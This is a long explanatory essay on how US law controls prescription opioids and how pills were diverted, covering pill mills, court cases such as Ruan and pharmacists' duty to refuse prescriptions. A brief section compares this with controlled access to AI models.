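# Prescription Opioid Diversion and What It Shows About Controlled Access to AI Models

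## How prescription opioids are legally supplied, and what diversion is

Opioids are drugs that act on the body the way morphine does. They relieve pain, but they can cause addiction, and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. Some, such as oxycodone and hydrocodone, are ordinary medicines. Heroin has no accepted medical use in the United States, and fentanyl is made both as a licensed painkiller and in illegal laboratories. American law allows opioid medicines to reach patients only through a chain of licensed businesses and professionals. Starting in the late 1990s, billions of pills passed through that chain, and large quantities ended up with people they had not been prescribed for.

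The Controlled Substances Act (CSA) of 1970, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces, governs the supply of prescription opioids. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authorities Under the Controlled Substances Act to Combat the Opioid Crisis* (2018), Congress meant the act both to keep dangerous drugs out of illegal trade and to make sure that patients who need them can get them. A ban would achieve the first aim but stop patients from getting the drugs, so the CSA sets out what people may do with a controlled drug and makes anything else illegal, whereas most criminal laws name the acts they forbid.

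### Schedules and registration

The CSA sorts drugs into five schedules according to their medical use, their potential for abuse and the dependence they cause. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II drugs, which include oxycodone, morphine and prescription fentanyl, also carry a high risk of abuse and severe dependence, but doctors may prescribe them. Schedules III to V cover drugs with progressively lower risks. Pharmacists may not refill a Schedule II prescription, so the patient needs a new one each time. Tablets that combine hydrocodone with another painkiller, then the most prescribed controlled medicine in the country, were in Schedule III until the DEA moved them to Schedule II in October 2014.

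Anyone who handles prescription opioids for a living must register with the DEA, including manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies, hospitals, doctors and researchers. *Statement of Demetra Ashley* (2017), testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee by the acting head of the DEA's diversion division, put the number of registrants at more than 1.7 million. Few registrants are at the top of the supply chain. *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, counted only about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors required to report suspicious orders.

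Registrants may transfer controlled drugs only to other registrants until the drugs reach a patient or are destroyed. They must keep records of stock and transactions, guard against theft and report to the DEA. Lawyers and officials call this the closed system of distribution. It is meant to ensure that some registrant can account for every tablet at all times.

### One tablet's route

Before a manufacturer presses a 30-milligram oxycodone tablet, the DEA has already set a national quota on the total amount of oxycodone that companies may make that year. The manufacturer stores the tablet securely, records it in an inventory and reports its sale.

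The buyer is usually a wholesale distributor, which supplies pharmacies. The law requires the distributor to run a system for spotting suspicious orders, meaning those of unusual size, pattern or frequency, and to report them to the DEA. The rule is meant to catch cases such as a small-town pharmacy suddenly tripling its oxycodone order.

A pharmacy can dispense the tablets only with a prescription. The prescriber, who will probably never handle them, must be a registrant and must be acting for a legitimate medical purpose. The pharmacist has a separate legal duty, known as corresponding responsibility, to refuse a prescription that fails that test, even if a doctor has signed it.

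Once drugs are in a patient's possession, they "are no longer part of the closed system of distribution", according to the DEA, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Patients do not register with the agency, and nobody counts the tablets once they are taken home.

The records along this route can show who held the tablet and when, but not whether it was going to a person in pain. The law leaves most of that judgement to the distributor, the prescriber and the pharmacist.

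### What counts as diversion

Diversion is the movement of a legally made drug out of the closed system into unauthorised hands. Official definitions differ slightly. The DEA has described it as the redirection of drugs with lawful uses "into illicit channels". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General audit's definition covers drugs that people sell or exchange in the illegitimate market, which on a strict reading excludes a tablet that a man gives his sister for her bad back. The broader sense is more useful here because such gifts matter a great deal.

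A sale between two registrants can also be diversion, even when all the paperwork is in order. Joseph Rannazzisi, then a senior DEA official, told Congress in 2014 that distributors divert drugs when they "blindly sell" to rogue pharmacies, and that practitioners do so when they prescribe without a legitimate medical purpose.

Overprescribing is different from diversion. A surgeon who in good faith sends a patient home with sixty tablets when ten would have been enough has made a poor medical decision, but the supply is lawful. The tablets are still in authorised hands, although the patient now has fifty spare ones at home. The distinction is less clear in practice. When the DEA explained to the auditors how OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, had been diverted, it listed overprescribing alongside fraud and theft.

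Illicit manufacture is even further from diversion. Heroin and illicitly made fentanyl were never inside the closed system, so no pharmacist or wholesaler could have stopped them.

Pills are diverted by several routes, each of which evades the checks differently. In a pill mill, a clinic that supplies large amounts of controlled drugs without a legitimate medical purpose, the prescriber who should prevent diversion takes part in it. Doctor shoppers visit several prescribers to collect more than any one of them would supply, and each doctor may be honest and unaware of the others. Forgers bypass the prescriber and need to deceive only the pharmacist. Thieves, who include staff at every stage from factory to pharmacy, bypass both. People also share or sell pills that a pharmacy has lawfully dispensed to them, and no check remains at that point.

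Black-market prices for prescription opioids were typically five to ten times retail, by Ashley's account, and a 30-milligram oxycodone tablet sold for $30 to $40 on the street. At that price, a patient's monthly bottle of ninety tablets would be worth roughly $3,000.

### Where misused pills come from

The main evidence on the routes is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a yearly federal survey of people aged 12 or older run by the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). The survey asks people who misused a prescription pain reliever in the past year where they got the last one. In 2024 about 8.0 million people had misused one, and their answers are broken down below. The two figures marked "about" come from subtraction.

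| Source of the pain reliever last misused, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Friend or relative, free | 31.3% |
| Friend or relative, bought | 6.9% |
| Friend or relative, taken without asking | 4.0% |
| Prescription from one doctor | 40.5% |
| Prescriptions from more than one doctor | about 1.9% |
| Stolen from a doctor's office, clinic, hospital or pharmacy | 1.3% |
| Drug dealer or other stranger | 7.6% |
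| Some other way | about 6.4% |

Friends and relatives account for 42.3% in all. Ashley gave the Senate a figure of 53%, from the 2016 survey, and in 2013 and 2014 SAMHSA found that 50.5% had got their last pills from a friend or relative for free. Some of the apparent decline may be real, but the survey's methods changed in between. SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* warns against combining the 2025 data with anything from 2020 or earlier, and the 2024 survey belongs to the newer series. Within that series, the number of people misusing prescription opioids fell from 8.5 million in 2021 to 6.9 million in 2025 (the 2025 figure is from SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*, 2026).

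These figures are shares of misuse, which is broader than diversion. The survey counts any use that a doctor did not direct, including taking one's own tablets more often than the label allows. Much of the 40.5% is probably patients overusing their own prescriptions, which is not diversion. Seven in ten respondents said their main reason for misuse was to relieve physical pain, and 9.1% said it was to feel good or get high.

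The survey also counts people rather than pills. Someone who once took a leftover tablet from an aunt counts as much as someone who buys thirty a week from a dealer, so the dealers' share of the pills could be far larger than 7.6%. The sample could also understate that share because it leaves out groups in which drug use is heavy. Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact* points out that the survey does not reach people who live outside or in their cars, or who are in jail or prison.

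An older round of the survey asked where friends and relatives had got the pills they shared. Drug Policy Facts' *Source For Pain Relievers Used Non-Medically* reproduces the results for people who had received their last pills free from a friend or relative in 2010–2011. Of these, 81.6% said that the giver had obtained the pills from just one doctor, and only 1.9% said that the giver had bought them from a dealer or stranger. If that pattern still held in 2024, about a quarter of all the pills in the table would have come free from someone with a single prescriber. Adding the people who used their own single prescriber brings the total to around two thirds. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys with different methods and relies on people knowing where a relative's pills came from. Still, it suggests that most misused pills go back to one doctor's prescription that one pharmacy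 filled, so gatekeepers may have some influence even over pills shared at home.

The survey cannot show whether a gate failed, because "one doctor" could be the careful surgeon who prescribed the sixty tablets or the owner of a pill mill. In the pill-mill case, a pill shared at a kitchen table does trace back to failures by the prescriber, the pharmacist who filled the prescription and perhaps the distributor that supplied the pharmacy. They were the last people able to prevent the sharing, since the law has no check inside the home.

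### OxyContin and the three waves of deaths

People most associate the start of the crisis with OxyContin, a time-release form of oxycodone that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996 for chronic pain. Each tablet held a large dose because it was designed to release the drug over many hours. Crushing the tablet released the whole dose at once, and people could then swallow, inhale or inject it.

Purdue promoted OxyContin well beyond cancer care, to general practitioners who treated long-lasting pain. In 2007 an affiliate, Purdue Frederick, pleaded guilty to a federal charge of misbranding. It admitted that some supervisors and employees had marketed the drug as less addictive and less subject to abuse than other pain medicines. Emergency room visits for oxycodone overdoses had already more than doubled between 1998 and 2000, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, and the number of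 Americans who admitted to abusing prescription drugs of any kind had risen from 2.5 million in 1998 to 4.8 million in 2001. Neither figure is specific to OxyContin.

Public health researchers usually divide the opioid deaths since then into three waves. Deaths involving prescription opioids rose from the late 1990s, heroin deaths began to climb steeply around 2010, and illicit fentanyl drove the third wave from about 2013. The waves are connected, though the strength of the connection is easy to overstate. Nearly 80% of people who began abusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid, but Ashley also told the Senate that the vast majority of people who misuse prescription opioids never go on to heroin. Both can be true because far more people misuse prescription opioids than illicit ones.

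In 2017 the United States recorded 70,237 overdose deaths, of which 47,600 involved an opioid. Deaths kept rising until they peaked in 2022. The overdose death rate then fell by 29.1% by 2024, and SHADAC, a health data centre at the University of Minnesota, attributes most of the fall to fewer deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl. *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), a release from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives provisional figures of 69,973 overdose deaths in 2025, 44,564 of them involving opioids, which is close to the 2017 level. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports that the decline has continued, with deaths down 12% in the year ending in March 2026, although they rose in 430 counties.

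Diversion alone directly caused very few of these recent deaths. In the twelve months to August 2025, an estimated 47,000 people died of overdoses involving opioids, and fentanyl was present in more than 45,000 of those deaths, according to the Partnership to End Addiction's *US overdose deaths continue decline in 2025*. Most of that fentanyl came from illegal laboratories. The national death toll is therefore a poor measure of how well the closed system works today, though it was a much better one in 2005.

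### Controlled access to AI models

AI developers face a related supply problem. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and no one can refuse them. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights private and offers the model through a service that can vet users, limit what they do, monitor them and cut them off. Other firms often stand between the developer and the user, such as cloud platforms that resell the model or software companies that build it into their products. The drug system is a useful comparison because both systems rely on intermediaries to separate good uses from bad. A request for help finding a software flaw may come from the software's owner or from an attacker, just as two patients with the same complaint may want oxycodone for different reasons. In both cases, someone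 who profits from the sale has to judge what the request is for.

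## Prescribers and the test of legitimate medical purpose

A federal regulation dating from 1971 requires prescribers to act for a legitimate medical purpose. The current text, *Purpose of issue of prescription* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, also requires that the prescriber be acting "in the usual course of his professional practice".

An order that fails the test does not count as a prescription, even if a licensed doctor signed it. Section 841 of the CSA, the main drug-trafficking offence, forbids knowingly or intentionally distributing a controlled drug "except as authorized". Doctors are authorised to supply opioids only through valid prescriptions, so those who supply them without one face the same charge as a street dealer, with penalties of up to life imprisonment.

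The regulation does not define either phrase. It sets no maximum dose, requires no examination and lists no conditions that justify an opioid. The Supreme Court called the wording ambiguous in 2006, and lower courts have had to interpret it case by case.

### Why the test is hard to apply

No scan or blood test measures pain. A scan can show a damaged disc in someone who feels nothing, and some people in severe pain have normal scans. Doctors therefore depend heavily on what patients tell them, and a person who plans to sell opioids can describe the same symptoms as a person who needs them.

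The "usual course" of practice also changes over time, because it depends on what other doctors do. Noah (2019) traces the change in *Federal Regulatory Responses to the Prescription Opioid Crisis*. Until the 1980s most American doctors were reluctant to use opioids. Late in that decade specialists began to argue that doctors were undertreating pain, and some dismissed their colleagues' caution as "opiophobia". They had little evidence to support long-term use. Doctors widely cited a five-sentence letter from 1980 as proof that addiction was rare. A systematic review in 2015 still found too little research to say whether long-term opioid treatment worked for chronic pain. In 2016 the CDC advised doctors to try other treatments first and to limit most opioid prescriptions for acute pain to three to seven days.

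A doctor who prescribed months of oxycodone for chronic back pain would have looked reckless in 1985, fairly ordinary in 2005 and careless by 2017, although the regulation stayed the same. If most of a profession adopts a bad practice, a test based on the usual course of practice will do little to stop it.

Noah puts more blame on the large number of well-meaning doctors who were too easily misled than on the "venal operators of pill mills". He would have let only a narrow group of physicians prescribe opioids. That would have made prescribing easier to supervise, but patients far from an approved doctor would probably have been left with untreated pain.

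### What a prosecutor must prove

Courts disagreed for years about doctors who broke the rule without realising it. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the main point in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which joined the appeals of two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn. Ruan and a partner, John Patrick Couch, owned a pain clinic and an affiliated pharmacy in Mobile, Alabama. Ruan had been sentenced to 21 years and Kahn to 25.

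Ruan had asked the trial judge to tell jurors that they could convict him only if he knew his prescriptions fell outside his authority. The judge refused and told the jurors to compare his conduct with generally accepted medical practice. Under that instruction, a doctor who sincerely believed he was treating pain properly could go to prison if a reasonable doctor would have disagreed.

The Supreme Court rejected that approach. Once a defendant produces some evidence that he was authorised to prescribe, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knowingly or intentionally acted without authority. Justice Breyer, writing for six justices, reasoned that prescribing is normally useful work and that only the lack of authority makes it criminal. The vague regulation and heavy penalties strengthened the case for requiring a guilty mind. Without that requirement, doctors might avoid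 acceptable treatment because it was too close to criminal conduct.

The government had proposed an intermediate standard that would let jurors convict a doctor who had not made an objectively reasonable effort to practise medicine properly. The majority thought this would make negligence enough to convict a doctor of a serious crime. Government lawyers also warned that bad doctors would escape conviction by claiming eccentric views about medicine. Breyer replied that prosecutors can prove knowledge through circumstantial evidence, and that the more unreasonable a doctor's claimed belief is, the less likely jurors are to accept it. The other three justices agreed only with the result. Justice Alito, writing for them, argued that doctors should be able to defend themselves by showing that they had prescribed in subjective good faith.

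The effect on convictions has been mixed. When Ruan's case returned to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, the judges ordered a new trial on nine distribution counts against him and Couch. They upheld the remaining convictions, including one for taking payments from the drug company Insys in return for prescribing more of its fentanyl. The conspiracy convictions stood because the jury could convict on that charge only if it found that the doctors knew the plan was unlawful. The Tenth Circuit, by contrast, threw out all of Kahn's convictions.

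In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Robbins and Ranzenhofer (2023), who represented Ruan and Couch, asked the Supreme Court to resolve the difference. They argued that some judges were still letting juries convict doctors for knowingly departing from what other doctors usually do, and that this could discourage new treatments. The court declined to hear the case in November 2023.

Appeals courts have upheld other convictions. The Second Circuit found that a trial judge's jury instructions were wrong under Ruan but that the error was harmless. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit applied the subjective test and affirmed a doctor's conviction for unlawfully distributing oxycodone, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Criminal* (2026). A Sixth Circuit panel upheld the convictions of three doctors the same year. Judge Bloomekatz, who wrote the opinion, described the place where they had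 worked as a pill mill presented as an addiction clinic.

These rulings suggest that prosecutors can still convict doctors who knowingly work in pill mills. They are weaker evidence about careless doctors, because appeals courts hear only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring and won. The rulings also don't show how many investigations now end without a charge.

### A deceived doctor, a lax doctor and a cash clinic

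Suppose a woman with an old back injury describes pain she no longer feels. Her doctor examines her, reads her scan, discusses other treatments and prescribes a month of oxycodone, which she then sells. The tablets have been diverted, but the doctor has passed both parts of the test. He is not liable for what the patient secretly planned, because the test covers only why and how he prescribed. Opioids can therefore leave the closed system even when no gatekeeper breaks a rule.

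Suppose the doctor believes every patient, barely examines anyone and never asks for earlier records. Before 2022, an Eleventh Circuit jury could convict him for prescribing outside the usual course of professional practice even if he thought he was helping. It now has to find that he knew his prescribing was unauthorised. His carelessness is not a crime in itself, but it is still evidence that he knew, because jurors may doubt that anyone with medical training could have noticed so little.

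State medical boards can discipline such a doctor without proving a crime, and the DEA can take action against his registration. Boards handle far more of these cases than the criminal courts. A late 2017 newspaper count cited by Noah found that more than 1,000 doctors had gone before medical boards for improper opioid prescribing since 2016, while nearly 150 had faced opioid charges in federal court.

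A clinic that takes only cash looks worse, but cash payment proves little on its own because patients without insurance may have no other way to pay. What else the doctor sees and hears matters more. In *United States v. Duldulao*, an Eleventh Circuit opinion, Pryor (2023) describes a Tampa clinic that accepted cash or cards but no insurance. It had an examination table and almost no other medical equipment. Its doctors saw 30 to 40 patients a day in short, timed appointments, and untrained front-desk staff wrote out the prescriptions for them to sign. Patients could bribe the staff to skip drug tests. When the doctors went on holiday, they left behind signed, postdated prescriptions.

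An undercover officer visited one of the doctors, Medardo Santos, with an informant who posed as her boyfriend. She told Santos that she had been taking double her prescribed dose although her pain was no worse, and that she lived in Panama City, almost 400 miles away. Santos increased her supply. At a later visit the informant complained that she was "robbing" him of his pills, and Santos gave them both more oxycodone. Santos also wrote prescriptions for the informant in his absence, charged for the visit and filled in the file as though he had examined him.

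During these visits, the officers told Santos directly about the warning signs and recorded the exchanges and what he did next on video. This is the kind of evidence Ruan requires, beyond proof that he was a poor doctor. Even so, the jury acquitted him on two of the five distribution counts, and the appeals court vacated his convictions on the other three because the trial judge had used the old instruction. The conspiracy convictions of Santos and the doctor who had held the job before him stood.

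### How American Pain worked

In the late 2000s, buyers from across the eastern United States came to South Florida's many loosely regulated pain clinics. American Pain, owned by Christopher George, was among the largest. Prosecutors charged that George and his twin brother, Jeffrey, ran four clinics in Broward and Palm Beach counties, according to the DEA's summary of the indictment, *Thirty-Two Indicted In Broward And Palm Beach Counties* (2011). Robreno's appeal ruling in *United States v. Castronuovo* (2016) describes evidence from the later trial of two of the clinics' doctors.

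The business needed doctors above all, because only they could sign prescriptions and the clinics used their dispensing licences to buy pills. George advertised for them, in one case on Craigslist. He told Cynthia Cadet at her interview that the clinic did nothing but prescribe to people who "allege to be in pain". He offered her $75 for each patient and $1,000 a week for the use of her dispensing licence. Before collecting their weekly pay, doctors signed a form stating that they had neither seen nor done anything illegal.

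Prosecutors alleged that by 2010 American Pain's doctors were seeing close to 500 people a day and that about 80% of the prescriptions went to people with addresses outside Florida. Some had travelled from Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee and West Virginia. The clinics hired guards to deal with fights in the waiting rooms. Karimi, in *These Florida brothers ran one of the largest opioid ‘pill mills’*, describes a bouncer at the door telling people not to snort their pills in the car park because it might attract attention.

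The consultation that followed was brief. Cadet saw as many as 100 patients a day. On one day for which investigators had both video and patient records, she spent an average of 4 minutes and 40 seconds with each. She prescribed 21,650 oxycodone tablets that day, 15,860 of them in the 30-milligram strength, along with 3,600 tablets of the sedative Xanax. Even if she saw 100 patients, she prescribed an average of more than 200 oxycodone tablets per patient. A government expert in the Tampa case testified that he usually allowed 30 to 35 minutes for a new pain patient and 20 for a follow-up.

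Patients could then buy the pills at the clinic, so no independent pharmacist saw the prescription. A wholesaler still had to supply the clinic, and Cadet signed supplier forms that understated how many patients she saw, how many received controlled drugs and how many came from other states. Prosecutors also charged the owner of one wholesaler, alleging that his company supplied about a million doses after the DEA warned it about the clinics.

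The last step was resale, and people drove so far because the pills sold for much more on the street. According to the indictment, the four clinics distributed about 20 million oxycodone pills between 2008 and early 2010 and made more than $40 million, or roughly $2 a pill. Ashley later told the Senate that the street price was $30 to $40 a pill. At that price, the 30-milligram tablets Cadet prescribed that day would have sold for about half a million dollars, while her fees for 100 patients would have come to $7,500.

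The same indictment described an online version of the scheme, in which a company Jeffrey George controlled allegedly sold anabolic steroids and doctors allegedly issued thousands of prescriptions without the in-person examinations that federal law required. An online seller like this needed even less from its doctors than the clinics did. It had no waiting room full of visibly ill people, so there was less for a doctor to notice or a neighbour to report.

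Federal agents searched the clinics in March 2010. New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *Inside Christopher George's $40 Million Pill Mill* reports that most of the 32 people charged pleaded guilty and that Christopher George was sentenced to more than 17 years. Cadet and another doctor, Joseph Castronuovo, went to trial. After 31 days of evidence, the jury acquitted them of every drug charge, including those over patients' deaths, and convicted them only of conspiring to launder money. Cadet received six and a half years and Castronuovo 18 months.

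That verdict came years before Ruan, when the Eleventh Circuit's rule made convictions easier to win. It also seems inconsistent, because the laundering conviction depended on the doctors knowing that their pay came from unlawful sales. Jurors may find it easier to conclude that a doctor knew where the money came from than that a particular prescription was a crime. Whatever their reasons, video, pay records and enormous pill counts had not been enough to secure a drug conviction.

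### Closing the Florida clinics

For Operation Pill Nation, the DEA sent undercover agents posing as patients to 40 South Florida clinics, where they made at least 340 purchases over a year, according to Fox News (2014). The arrests began on February 23, 2011, when officers detained 22 people and seized 70 vehicles and more than $2.2 million in cash, according to the DEA (2011). That first operation eventually led to 47 arrests, including 17 doctors and five clinic owners, according to The Health Law Firm's *Florida’s Pill Mills Still a Target*.

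A second operation followed in central Florida in October 2011. The two operations led to 118 arrests and closed at least 40 clinics. The DEA also used suspension orders, which can stop a registrant from handling controlled drugs before any trial.

Florida's legislature meanwhile passed a law that barred pain clinics from dispensing the drugs they prescribed. The law also limited how many pain pills a doctor could prescribe and regulated who could own a clinic, as Becker's ASC's *Agents' Sweep of South Florida Pain Clinics Nets 40,000 Pills* reported. Agents confiscated more than 40,000 pills on the first day of enforcement, although many clinics had already got rid of their stock.

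The dispensing ban stopped pain clinics from selling pills on site, which was central to the American Pain model. A doctor could still write a bad prescription, but the buyer now had to take it to an outside pharmacist, who could refuse it. Officials could enforce the ban without settling any medical question, because they only had to check whether a clinic had pills for sale. Prosecutors who rely on the legitimate-purpose test, by contrast, have to work out what a doctor was thinking.

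The rules greatly reduced the number of pain clinics, according to NADDI (2025), an association of drug diversion investigators. But that reduction does not measure how many fewer pills were diverted, because buyers could move elsewhere and the remaining clinics could adapt. The Tampa clinic hired Santos in 2014, three years after the crackdown. It asked patients for a Florida driving licence and a recent scan, so its files would have looked better than American Pain's. The undercover officer told Santos that she filled her prescriptions in Alabama, where pharmacies asked for less paperwork.

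The DEA's *Federal Investigation Takes Down New Breed Of Pill Mills In Florida* describes a network of nine clinics from Pensacola to Miami whose head had read the public records of Pill Nation and similar enforcement operations to learn how to avoid scrutiny. The problem has not entirely gone away. In 2025 another federal investigation involved a South Florida pain clinic, and WUSF (2025) found no disciplinary action on the state's record for the doctor who ran it.

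### Resale and paperwork in ordinary practice

Raids and prosecutions suited clinics where the doctor was part of the scheme. Most prescribers were not part of one, but the resale market affected them too. The economist Molly Schnell modelled this effect in *Physician Behavior in the Presence of a Secondary Market* (2017). Doctors in the model care about both their income and their patients' health, but some give health much more weight than others. Each decides how severe a patient's pain must be before prescribing an opioid.

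In Schnell's model, the chance to resell the drug gives people with little or no pain a reason to see a doctor. Doctors who worry about harm become stricter, because some of the tablets may go to people who will misuse them. Doctors who care mainly about fees gain customers and have less reason to refuse. This widens the gap between strict and lenient doctors, and patients who want pills to sell have a strong incentive to find the lenient ones. Strict doctors may also refuse some patients in real pain. Making the average doctor more careful may therefore not be enough, since a small number of lenient prescribers can supply a large resale market.

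Small obstacles to prescribing can also matter. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to write prescriptions for Schedule II drugs on special triplicate forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another and the third went to the state. The forms made each prescription more trouble to write and gave officials a record of it, but did not change the legal test.

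Alpert, Evans, Lieber and Powell used this difference in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022). Court documents showed that Purdue saw the forms as a serious obstacle to sales, and suggested that it marketed OxyContin less in those states. The economists found that the triplicate states received about half as much OxyContin per person as other states in the years after the launch. Before 1996, the triplicate states had higher overdose death rates than the others. Soon afterwards they had lower rates, and their overdose deaths grew more slowly for the next two decades.

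The reversal is good evidence that OxyContin's introduction and marketing caused many of the deaths elsewhere, because a lasting difference between the two groups of states could not easily explain why they changed places. It is less useful for judging the forms themselves, because doctors in the triplicate states had more paperwork and also heard less from Purdue's sales staff, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the two. There were also only five such states, so another event in one or two of the largest could have affected the result.

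## Pharmacists and the duty to refuse a prescription

Unless a clinic sells its own pills, no one can get opioids with a doctor's prescription until a pharmacist agrees to fill it. The pharmacy is the last registrant that can stop a tablet before it leaves the closed system.

The pharmacist's duty to refuse, known as corresponding responsibility, comes from the same regulation as the doctor's legitimate-purpose test. Under the current text in the eCFR, a pharmacist who knowingly fills an order that fails the test is subject to the same penalties as the doctor who wrote it.

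Doctors and pharmacists still have different jobs. A doctor examines the patient and decides on treatment. A pharmacist makes no diagnosis, rarely sees the medical file and need not agree that an opioid was the best choice. A pharmacist who would have tried physiotherapy first can properly fill the prescription, but the law forbids filling one that the pharmacist knows was not written for real treatment.

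The word "knowingly" protects a pharmacist who is fooled by a good forgery. It gives less protection to one who avoids asking questions, because courts generally treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. Pharmacists are also responsible for their own decision to fill a prescription. Pharmacy Times raises the case of a prescriber who hears the pharmacist's concerns and still wants the prescription filled. The prescriber's insistence does not excuse a pharmacist who knows the prescription is not legitimate.

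### Red flags

The regulation lists no warning signs. Pharmacists and DEA officials use the term "red flag" for any fact that makes a prescription more likely to be illegitimate. Some red flags concern the patient, who may have driven for hours, paid cash or come back well before the last supply should have run out. Others concern the prescriber. If a clinic's patients all bring in prescriptions for the same drug at the same strength and quantity, the doctor is probably not treating them as individuals.

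Certain combinations of drugs are red flags in themselves. The best known is the "trinity", which the Justice Department's *Nationwide Lawsuit Filed in Rhode Island Alleging CVS Knowingly Dispensed Controlled Substances* defines as an opioid, a benzodiazepine and a muscle relaxant. Benzodiazepines are sedatives such as Xanax. Like opioids, they slow breathing, so taking both is more dangerous than taking either alone.

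A red flag is a reason to investigate, and most red flags have innocent explanations. To resolve one, the pharmacist has to find the explanation and check it, which often means phoning the prescriber. Pharmacy Times advises that filling the prescription is usually appropriate if the call settles every concern.

Phoning the doctor works well against forgers, because the doctor will say that he never wrote the prescription, but badly against pill mills, where the doctor will confirm everything. A pharmacist who suspects the doctor needs other evidence, such as the pharmacy's own records or a warning from a colleague at another branch.

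### One prescription at the counter

Suppose a 52-year-old man comes into a pharmacy for the first time at half past five on a Friday. His prescription is for 120 tablets of 30-milligram oxycodone, a benzodiazepine and a muscle relaxant. He lives 70 miles away and wants to pay cash.

The pharmacist sees at least three red flags: the distance, the cash and the trinity. She checks that the doctor's registration is current and asks the man why he came so far. He says that he lost his insurance along with his job and that two pharmacies nearer home had run out of oxycodone, all of which could be true.

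The pharmacist phones the clinic. The doctor may describe a spinal injury, explain why the patient has needed this dose for four years and discuss the risk of combining the drugs. That account is specific and fits what the patient told her, so she can reasonably fill the prescription and note the call. But if a receptionist says the doctor approves everything, and the pharmacist remembers two other customers that week with prescriptions for the same three drugs from the same clinic, she should refuse.

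The decision is hardest when nobody answers and the clinic is shut until Monday. If she waits and the man is a genuine patient, he will spend the weekend in pain and, after four years of daily opioids, will probably go into withdrawal. He might buy pills from a dealer to get through it, and those could contain illicit fentanyl. If she fills the prescription and he is a dealer, he can sell the oxycodone for $3,600 to $4,800 at the street prices Ashley gave the Senate.

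The pharmacist may never find out whether she wrongly refused a patient or filled a bad prescription. A patient she wrongly turns away will go elsewhere or go without, and few officials will hear of it. But a bad prescription she fills stays in the pharmacy's records, where an investigator can find it years later. Fear of losing her licence therefore pushes her towards refusing, while her employer's sales targets push her towards filling, whatever the condition of the man's back.

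### Kermit and Williamson

Some pharmacists had far stronger evidence than that and filled the prescriptions anyway. *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a report by the House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff, traces opioid shipments to small pharmacies in southwestern West Virginia.

Kermit had 406 residents at the 2010 census. Between 2006 and 2009, its Sav-Rite pharmacy received more than 11.28 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone, or nearly 28,000 per resident. By the autumn of 2011, the total was about 13 million. The per-resident figure exaggerates somewhat because a rural pharmacy also serves the surrounding countryside, so a comparison with other pharmacies is fairer. In February 2008, an average rural West Virginia pharmacy received about 22,500 doses of hydrocodone a month. A handwritten note in a wholesaler's file on Sav-Rite recorded 332,500 for that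 month, almost 15 times as many.

Staff from the wholesaler, H.D. Smith, visited the pharmacy in November 2008. A pharmacy technician told them that 90 to 95% of the prescriptions were for controlled drugs. According to the DEA's guidance, controlled drugs usually make up 5 to 20% of a pharmacy's purchases. The technician also agreed that the pharmacy handled about 54,000 doses a day, and apparently saw nothing odd in the number. It cannot be right, since shipments over the four years averaged fewer than 8,000 doses a day. The owner, James Wooley, implied that diversion was likely and mentioned that he was a defendant in a wrongful death lawsuit.

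Wooley later pleaded guilty over a 2006 scheme in which Sav-Rite filled fraudulent prescriptions for patients of a local clinic. The original plea offer included no prison time, which troubled the judge, and Wooley eventually received six months. Courts had already sent the clinic's owner and two doctors to prison.

Williamson, about a 25-minute drive away, had roughly 3,000 residents and two pharmacies four blocks apart, Tug Valley and Hurley Drug. Together, the pharmacies received 20.8 million doses over about a decade. In February 2008, two doctors wrote about 87% of the hydrocodone prescriptions that Tug Valley filled. One of those doctors also wrote 69% of Hurley's. Her prescriptions at the two pharmacies totaled about 251,000 doses that month, roughly 11 times what an average rural pharmacy received for all its patients.

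The owner of Tug Valley Pharmacy testified in a civil case that it filled 150 to 200 prescriptions a day from a single clinic, which closed after a federal raid in 2010. A pharmacist there could see from the pharmacy's own dispensing records that something was wrong, without having to judge anyone's pain.

The evidence of guilt is stronger against Wooley, who admitted a crime, than against the pharmacists in Williamson. People who had become addicted sued Tug Valley and other pharmacies there. The pill counts support their complaint but do not by themselves prove what each pharmacist knew. The committee chose the two towns because newspapers had already reported extraordinary shipments, so we can infer little from them about a typical independent pharmacy.

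The duty to refuse becomes weak when the pharmacist owns the shop. If nine in ten prescriptions are for controlled drugs, an owner who refuses the suspicious ones may soon have no business left, and there is no manager or colleague to insist that the owner refuse them. The wholesalers were the next safeguard, but they kept shipping despite their own duty to report suspicious orders.

Some pharmacies may supply opioids without any prescription. The DEA's *Diversion News* (2025) reports that the agency suspended Aspire RX in Philadelphia in April 2025, alleging that an audit had found more than 47,000 tablets missing, 33,600 of them 30-milligram oxycodone.

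### Speed and information at the national chains

A pharmacist at Walgreens, CVS or Walmart does not own the shop, so she has less to gain from any one sale than an owner would. She also has less control, because her employer decides how many people work each shift, how to measure their performance and whether its computers will block a prescriber at every branch. If she refuses a prescription on her own, the customer can try another branch of the same company.

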